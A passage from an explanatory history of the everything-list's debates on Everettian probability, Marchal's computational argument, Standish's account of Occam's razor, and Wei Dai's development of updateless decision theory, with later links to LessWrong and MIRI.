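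*The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability* (Baxter 2026) assigns probabilities to physical records, including records of an observer's death. If the observer survives in an outcome of weight p, that outcome has probability p, and survival becomes certain only if one first excludes the outcomes without a survivor. This assumes that a record's probability does not depend on anyone being there to have it, which defenders of quantum immortality may deny. Baxter leaves open how to value the outcomes.

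### Marchal's argument from computation to physics

Marchal told the list that the RSSA formally implies immortality and that the ASSA does not. He needed relative probabilities to argue that if minds are computations, physics cannot be fundamental. Marchal (2000) posted a fifteen-step version of the argument, *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, and Marchal (2004) reduced it to eight steps in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*.

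Marchal starts from three assumptions. The first is that a digital replacement for your brain, or for as much of the world as your mind depends on, would leave your experience unchanged if it were detailed enough. The second is that all universal computers can compute the same things. The third is that the truths of arithmetic do not depend on anyone knowing them.

If you would survive having your brain replaced by a digital one, you would also survive a machine that scans and destroys you in Brussels and rebuilds you in Helsinki. If it waited a year before rebuilding you, you would not notice. If it instead rebuilt you in both Washington and Moscow, each copy would write the name of its own city in its diary. An outside observer could predict all of this, but you could not predict which city you would see, and Marchal suggests a probability of one half for each. A delay in one city does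 not change this, since neither copy can detect it. Leaving the original alive in Brussels does not change it either, and neither does replacing the cities with good enough simulations.

The seventh step supposes that the universe is large enough to run a universal dovetailer forever. The program will reach your present state infinitely often and follow it with every continuation that a computer can produce. If you are about to drop a pen, then by the earlier steps, what you should expect to see depends on all those continuations, no matter how late they occur or what they run on. If pens reliably fall, it must be because the continuations in which they fall have most of the measure.

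One could escape the conclusion by saying that the universe is too small to run the dovetailer. The eighth step is meant to prevent this by showing that a mind does not depend on physical activity. Standish (2016) retells it in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*. In the thought experiment, someone films an artificial brain, whose parts signal to one another with light, during an experience. They then cut the connections and project the film onto the parts, so that each still lights up at the right time. The physical activity is the same, but the parts no longer compute anything. If the activity were enough for consciousness, one could keep removing idle parts until only the film remained, without ending the experience. Marchal concludes that experience belongs to the computation. He argues that arithmetic already contains every computation, so no physical computer is necessary, and physics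 must be derived from a measure over computations as seen from the inside.

Many critics reject the first assumption, that minds are computations. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) reviews the objection that if every object can count as running every program, calling minds computations explains nothing. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) revives an argument that computationalism implies that minds are almost everywhere. Marchal could agree with much of this, since his eighth step also concludes that physical activity is a poor guide to where minds are, but he keeps the assumption and gives up fundamental matter instead. He said explicitly that he was not arguing for his assumptions and that a contradiction would refute them.

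The eighth step is open to several objections. One is that a recording, unlike a real computation, would not respond if circumstances changed. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had addressed this in a similar argument by adding spare machines that take over if anything deviates from the recording. Since nothing does, they stay idle, and it seems absurd that connecting idle machinery could produce consciousness. Colin Klein replied in 2015 that a machine that looks up a stored answer does not perform the kind of computation that matters. Standish added that if many worlds exist, the spare machines are not idle, because the deviations happen in other branches. He concluded that the step works only in a universe with a single history. But he also thought that a multiverse contains all possible human experiences, so the seventh step applies there and Marchal's conclusion follows anyway.

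In *Consciousness is information?*, Kelly (2009) asked the list's members why they did not identify consciousness with information instead, which would remove Maudlin's problem. Papaioannou answered that any physical system would then be conscious. Kelly accepted the even stranger result that most observers see chaos.

Marchal described what may be the most serious weakness in his argument in a January 2000 post. Suppose he is copied into ten simulations, one of Washington and nine of Moscow, and the nine are exactly alike. If indistinguishable experiences count only once, the probability of Moscow is one half, not nine tenths. But applying that rule to single steps of a computation implies that everyone should see white noise, because a brain with n on-off inputs has 2^n possible next inputs, all counted equally. He therefore wanted to weigh whole histories, but he could not find the rule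 for doing so. Without that rule, the argument shows at most that physics must come from some measure over computations, and does not establish whether that physics would be ours.

He turned to logic instead. Marchal treated a statement p as physically certain if the machine proves p and does not prove its negation, which roughly means that p holds in every consistent continuation and that there is at least one. The second condition is needed because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If p is limited to statements that the dovetailer can verify, the resulting rules resemble quantum logic. Marchal took this as confirmation, but the result covers only certainties. In 2009 he said that why computations should interfere like waves was still an open problem.

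### Standish's explanation of Occam's razor

Standish, who later helped translate Marchal's book *The Amoeba's Secret* (2023), did propose a definite measure. In *White Rabbits, Measure and Max* (1999), he proposed an explanation of why Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler theories, works, and he developed the idea in *Why Occam's Razor*. He assumes that every infinite string of zeros and ones exists and that none counts for more than another. The complete collection contains no information, because nothing singles out any particular string, so he considers it equivalent to nothing. His book *Theory of Nothing* (2006) takes its title from this idea and also covers the doomsday argument and his debate with Mallah.

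An observer must make sense of a string in a finite time, so it reads only finitely many bits. If only the first n bits matter, the observer treats all strings that begin with them as the same world. These strings make up 2^(−n) of the total, so worlds with shorter descriptions have more measure. The general formula sums over all the beginnings that the observer reads in the same way, and it has the same form as the universal distribution. The observer takes the place of the universal Turing machine, and no Great Programmer is needed. Orderly worlds have short descriptions, while describing a dragon that forms out of the air would require specifying the states of some 10^30 molecules. Random bits further along the string don't disrupt this order, because the observer ignores them.

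Mazer doubted that equal weights are the natural choice. In *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"* (2001) he noted that one could just as well put all the weight on a single string. Standish answered that no global measure is required, because the question is what an observer like himself is most likely to see. This moves the problem of choosing a machine from the universe to the observer. An observer who read "dragon" into the first bit would meet dragons half the time, and Standish admitted that we may never know which kind of observer is most likely. He argued that evolution made us good at recognising patterns and ignoring noise, but evolution takes place in the orderly world that he wanted to explain.

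The opposite problem is that the shortest descriptions are of worlds too simple for life. Standish addressed this in *The importance of the observer in science* by requiring that what observers see be consistent with their own presence in the world. This is circular, because the observer helps determine the world and the world has to contain the observer, but he accepted the circularity as part of the theory. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion about Occam's razor by assuming that all computable universes exist and that our location among them is random, rather than by starting from how an observer reads descriptions.

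Standish also claimed to derive the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics. He assumes that observers exist in time, each sees one outcome from a range of possibilities, and the ordinary axioms of probability hold. He adds the possibilities, weighting each by the measure of the observers who choose to look for it, and lets the weights be complex numbers because that is the most general case. This step introduces most of what is distinctive about quantum mechanics, because complex weights allow possibilities to cancel. Standish acknowledged that an observer with a measure of −1 needs explaining, and suggested that such weights belong to observers who measure something incompatible with what we measure. But incompatible measurements are themselves a feature of quantum mechanics, so the derivation assumes part of what it is supposed to prove.

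## From probabilities to decisions: the road to updateless decision theory and LessWrong

The disputes over doomsday and immortality were about which observer-moment a person should expect. Dai was also interested in what someone who believes in all possible universes should do. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his thread *probability and decision theory* from March 1998, two months after the mailing list began. Over the next decade he came to think that people can make good decisions without settling what to expect.

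### An oracle with many copies

In February 2001 Dai described an oracle, a machine without consciousness that people build to maximise social welfare by answering their questions. Most proposals for sampling observers would exclude it, yet it can still use the theory that every universe exists. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every copy of itself that has significant measure and is considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen across all worlds if every copy gave that answer, then gives the best one. A person betting on a coin toss can do the same. The coin lands heads in some worlds and tails in others, and the person's copies cannot tell which they are in. The person need only compare what happens if all the copies take the bet with what happens if they all refuse.

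Schmidhuber was reminded of work by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who was combining algorithmic probability with decision theory in a general theory of AI. Mallah objected that the procedure still needs a measure to determine how much the heads worlds count relative to the tails worlds. He also thought any sane person's goals mainly concern conscious thoughts, so the problem of identifying these would remain. And if the oracle's simulations were too good, they would contain conscious beings, which would be excessive for deciding whether to buy one can of vegetables or two.

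Dai answered that people can care about any property of the whole structure of computation, conscious or not. He also argued that anthropic reasoning cannot exist apart from a decision theory, because nothing constrains a belief that has no effect on what you do.

### Measure as a degree of caring

In the December 2001 thread *relevance of the real measure*, Dai imagined two universes, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Their histories are the same until an experiment comes out differently in each. Beforehand, you can bet $10 at even odds on the result in A. Weighted by measure, the bet is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8, so the standard advice is to take it. But someone who cares only about what happens in B would refuse, and Dai did not think that was irrational.

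Finney compared this person to someone in a single universe who bets on a 10% chance because only the unlikely outcome matters to him. Finney argued that this might be rational in a sense but would go badly in practice, because measure determines what you are likely to experience. Dai replied that evolution would eliminate such people in a single universe, but that in a multiverse they would do very well in the universes they care about and badly in the others, like everyone else.

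Finney answered that you can't just choose whatever reality you like. If we simulated two worlds, he argued, writing 0.9 next to one would not make it more likely to be experienced, though running it nine times as often might. Dai replied that the inhabitants would not notice the extra runs either, and he did not see why they should care nine times as much about a world because it was run more often. In the same message he proposed dropping objective measure altogether. Under this proposal, all possible universes exist, and a measure is "an arbitrary and subjective choice" that expresses how much a person cares about each one.

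List members had used measure to explain why nobody sees flying rabbits. Under Dai's proposal, measure only expresses what people care about, so it can be a reason to ignore the rabbit universes but no longer explains why people are not in one. Dai thought that a prediction has no meaning until someone uses it to decide something, but Finney wanted the explanation as well.

Another member, George Levy, showed how much the choice of values matters. In his example, it makes sense for someone who values only their own survival to buy a lottery ticket and shoot themselves if they lose, whereas someone who values their family's welfare should buy life insurance and work overtime to pay for it.

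### A bet on pi and a search for equilibrium

In June 2002 Dai used a thought experiment to try to show that the self-sampling assumption is wrong. Four copies of you, A1, A2, B1 and B2, have to guess the millionth binary digit of pi. The experimenters show the correct digit to A1 and A2 and the wrong one to B1 and B2, and none of the copies knows which copy it is. A correct guess earns A1, B1 or B2 a very pleasant experience, worth U₁, and earns A2 a slightly less pleasant one, worth U₂. A wrong guess earns nothing.

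Since the copies reason alike, they will all trust the digit they see or all reverse it. If they trust it, A1 and A2 are right, which produces one experience of each kind. If they reverse it, B1 and B2 are right, which produces the better experience twice. Under the self-sampling assumption, each copy has a 1/4 chance of being any of the four, so trusting is worth U₁/4 + U₂/4 and reversing is worth U₁/2, which is always more. But Dai argued that a person might value variety, just as someone who prefers a TV to a stereo might still want one of each rather than two TVs. He proposed that you consider yourself to be all four copies "simultaneously" and choose between the two overall results.

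Finney replied that variety matters only when experiences can affect one another. The twentieth apple is worth less than the first because you are sick of apples by then, but if you were eating in twenty separate universes, you should have your favourite fruit in every one. Standish was not convinced by Dai's argument either. On 27 June, thirteen days after his first message, Dai retracted the claim that the assumption is incorrect and said he thought he had been misusing it. He still maintained his point about values, that knowing what happens in other branches can change what we want in this one. Finney later accepted this and gave the example of someone who slightly prefers apples but arranges to get an apple if a coin lands heads and an orange if it lands tails.

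That August, Dai proposed a general framework that drew on an article by the economist Barton Lipman about agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. Dai (2002) had recommended the article to the list in April, in *decision theory papers*. If the multiverse consists of all logically consistent universes, agents need this limitation to have any decisions to make, because an agent who knew every logical truth would already know what it was going to do.

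The framework treats a decision as a game among all the observer-moments that you might be, which may have different goals. To test a strategy a, assume that all of them follow it and ask whether any one would gain by switching to another strategy, a′. Leaving aside uncertainty about what causes what, the value of switching is

sum over s and m of P(s) × P(m given s) × u(m switches to a′ while the rest keep to a),

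where s is a possible description of the whole multiverse, m is an observer-moment you might be if s is true, and u is the utility of the result. If no switch is worth more than staying, a is an equilibrium. Dai noted that you can double the probability of being m, halve the utility at stake for m, and leave every decision unchanged. He concluded that nobody can say what the probabilities should be without also saying what the utilities should be.

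In one respect this was a step back from the oracle. Suppose two selfish copies of a person can each either take $1 or give the other copy $3. If both give, each gets $3, but a copy that alone switched to taking would get $4, so giving is not an equilibrium. The equilibrium is for both to take, which leaves each with $1. The oracle would have compared only the cases in which both copies do the same thing, and would have chosen to give.

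### The die and the ninety copies

Dai found a clearer case in September 2007. A mad scientist has destroyed your brain while scanning it and now runs you as a simulation, with no hope of escape. He throws a fair ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9, and will support your spouse and children if you guess correctly whether it shows 0. If it does show 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. All the copies run identically, so they must give the same answer.

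Each result occurs in one of ten universes with equal measure. The universe with a 0 contains 91 of the 100 copies of you, and the other nine contain one each. According to the ASSA, you should therefore be 91% confident that the die shows 0. But answering "0" gets your family the money in one universe, while answering "not 0" gets them the money in nine. Dai would answer "not 0" because the number of copies does not affect what he wants. He thought that the ASSA seems right only because nobody has ever copied a mind, so the measure of a person's experiences and the measure of what their choices affect have always risen and fallen together.

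Papaioannou replied that the case is lopsided, because the scientist copies you but not your family. If he copied them too, "0" would help 91 families and "not 0" only nine. The same would be true if each copy that guessed correctly got a reward. Dai's method handles both variations, since it only requires adding up the outcomes you care about, but the variations show that the original answer depends on the prize.

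Finney asked what would happen if the copies ran for days and became different people. The idea that you were probably one of the 91 would then be compelling, but you would still answer "not 0" for your family's sake. He concluded that the thought experiment was flawed, because people would ignore the probability even where it was plainly right. Dai drew the opposite conclusion, asking "why bother?" if we end up ignoring the probability.

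The case does not refute the ASSA, because a defender can accept the 91% probability and still answer correctly. The 91 copies win only one payment between them, so each can claim 1/91 of it. Answering "0" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 to each copy and "not 0" is worth 0.09, the same 1:9 ratio Dai found. A commenter on *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, where Dai reposted the argument, held that the probability can be correct even though the payment comes only once per universe. Another doubted the 91%, since specifying one of many copies takes extra bits under the universal distribution. Even so, Dai had shown that the measures of the outcomes determine the choice, rather than the probability.

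### Updateless decision theory

On 13 August 2009 Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* to LessWrong. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S takes an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. A universe is a program that runs S, perhaps in many places. S and any logically equivalent algorithm return the same Y wherever they run on X, so choosing Y affects all of those places at once, as in the case of the oracle.

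The programmers give S a list of programs that it cares about and a utility function U, which assigns a value to every combination E of histories that those programs could have. For each possible output Y, S estimates the probability P_Y(E) that the programs would run in that way if it returned Y. It then picks the Y that maximises

sum over E of P_Y(E) × U(E).

S never rules out a universe for conflicting with its observations, which is why the theory became known as updateless. It disregards a universe only if S's output makes no difference there. If S values what happens in each program independently of the others, the programs can have separate weights, which Dai treated as part of the agent's preferences. The general formula also covers Finney's fruit-lover, whose preferences concern the combination of worlds.

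The die case now involves ten programs, each with a weight of 1/10. The program in which the die shows 0 runs S 91 times on the same input, and each of the others runs it once. The family gets support in programs with a total weight of 1/10 if S returns "0" and 9/10 if S returns "not 0". The number of runs doesn't affect these totals, and the figure of 91% never appears.

Dai also showed that the theory reproduces ordinary learning. If an AI has to predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white ones, its best policy is to give red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 on the second. It finds this policy by searching for the one that scores best over all possible orders of the balls.

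The two approaches recommend different choices in counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor of people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100, and on tails it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. In Dai's version the AI starts with $100. If it would pay on heads, it ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it has $100 either way. Dai's agent pays, but an agent that updates on seeing heads refuses because it can no longer get the $10,000.

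This problem came from LessWrong. Dai presented the theory as a synthesis of ideas from the forum and "a few of my own". Members had been discussing Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects you to leave a second box behind. Yudkowsky had a solution called timeless decision theory, but he had not published it, and Dai had little hope that he would soon. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes Dai's theory as something like a guess at what Yudkowsky's would be.

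Dai brought with him the idea that all copies choose together, the interpretation of weights as preferences, and a concern with agents who do not know every logical truth. He later said that anthropic reasoning was his original reason for thinking in the updateless direction. The problems he had posed on the list involved copies that exist in some universe. Problems with predictors introduced the possibility that a choice can also matter through a calculation that merely gives the same answer. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post from November 2010, summed up the theory as "You're all your copies at once", and Dai had said almost the same thing in his argument about pi.

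In February 2010 Dai noticed that his theory could fail when two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, win money only by choosing different options. Each copy considers only its own input, so both could choose the same option. In the corrected version, UDT1.1, each copy first chooses the best complete policy, such as "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2", and then does what that policy prescribes for its own number.

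### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

In *everything-list and the Singularity*, posted on 14 March 2010, Dai (2010) told the list that Tegmark had joined the advisory board of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky had founded the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to speed up the development of AI, and only later turned to the risks and to making advanced AI safe. Bostrom was already on the board, and Schmidhuber had spoken at the 2009 Singularity Summit. So all three authors whose papers Dai had recommended in 1998 now had some connection with the institute or with the summit.

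Dai had also visited the institute for a small workshop on decision theory, where participants were very receptive to the idea of all possible universes. He learned that many of them had followed the everything-list for years. This is the best evidence that the list reached people who worked on AI risk, though it doesn't show which of their ideas came from the list. Dai described a "very strong correlation" between the two sets of interests, and he had been interested in the singularity, the idea that smarter-than-human AI could transform the world very quickly, before he started the list. The founding authors' connections may also reflect these shared interests, and a speaking invitation is a weaker tie than a board seat.

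He invited members to join him on LessWrong, where he was spending most of his time. He liked the voting, the threaded comments and the strict standards of clarity, but warned that newcomers should learn the site's ideas before arguing with people. Some members stayed sceptical of the subject. One, writing as Skeletori, argued that a self-improving AI would face such a vast search problem that it would get stuck for long periods instead of accelerating.

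### Uncomputable universes and AI

In 2007, Dai warned that an AI built on UDASSA could never accept uncomputable phenomena, whatever it observed. This concern also shaped his new theory. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes universes as programs only for simplicity, and allows for uncomputable ones. Dai suggested that an AI should by default have preferences over all mathematical structures, since we can't rule out that they all exist.

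This removes the ban on uncomputable universes, but a related problem remains. Dai proposed to express the preferences in a formal set theory, but he had noted in 2007 that some conceivable things do not fit into one. If the programmers leave out a kind of universe, an updateless AI gives it no weight, even if it does not believe such a universe is impossible. Since the AI never revises its weights, no observation can correct the omission.

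Hutter's theory of AI is open to the original warning because its ideal agent predicts observations with a version of the universal distribution. In 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* showed that an unlucky choice of universal machine can make this agent misbehave drastically, even in computable universes. The paper belongs to a research programme that was already under way when Schmidhuber mentioned it to the list, so it is better seen as a parallel to Dai's concern than as a result of it. Dai pursued the matter in a 2012 LessWrong post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, about the method of prediction based on the universal distribution. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, from November 2025, he listed Solomonoff induction, UDASSA and UDT among the ideas whose problems he had tried to make clear to others.

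### Later work and Dai's doubts

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2017) proposed what he called the anthropic version of UDT and applied it to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she does not remember any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree over whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

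Armstrong argued that Sleeping Beauty can decide what to do without settling the probability of tails, once she knows how much she cares about her other wakings. Suppose each time she wakes she can pay x dollars for a ticket that is worth $1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total over all wakings, she gains 2(1 − x) on tails and loses x on heads, so she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she cares about the average per waking, she gains only 1 − x on tails, so she should buy only below 1/2. The two sides' probabilities would suggest the same prices, but here the prices come from her values. Armstrong treated the doomsday argument in the same way and concluded that it gives no reason to fear extinction beyond the ordinary evidence.

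MIRI developed a variant called functional decision theory, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticised in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He began from the standard view that people can benefit from being irrational. If a blackmailer knows that her victim would rather let the secret out than pay, she has no reason to threaten him. On the standard view, a victim who has already received the threat should still pay, because paying is now better for him than letting the secret out. Defenders of Dai's approach think that if refusing is the better policy, it is also the rational act. Counterfactual mugging raises the same disagreement, and calculating the payoffs does not resolve it, because both sides accept them.

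In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He listed seven open problems. One, which goes back to Papaioannou's objection, is that UDT assumes an agent does not favour itself over its copies, but humans seem to. Another, which recalls Finney's argument of 2001, is that if different approaches to anthropic reasoning are really different preferences, it is unclear where those preferences are supposed to come from.

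Other problems arise when agents interact. If most of a population cooperates because they assume others reason the same way, a few who ignore any link between their choices and others' can do better by defecting. People also can't inspect their own source code, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their choices are logically connected to anyone else's. And nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm returned an output that it doesn't return. LessWrong's page on the theory still describes its handling of such logical uncertainty as unfinished.

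By then Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people solve them. He was still discussing it in June 2026, in Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*. The topics included whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of the leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.
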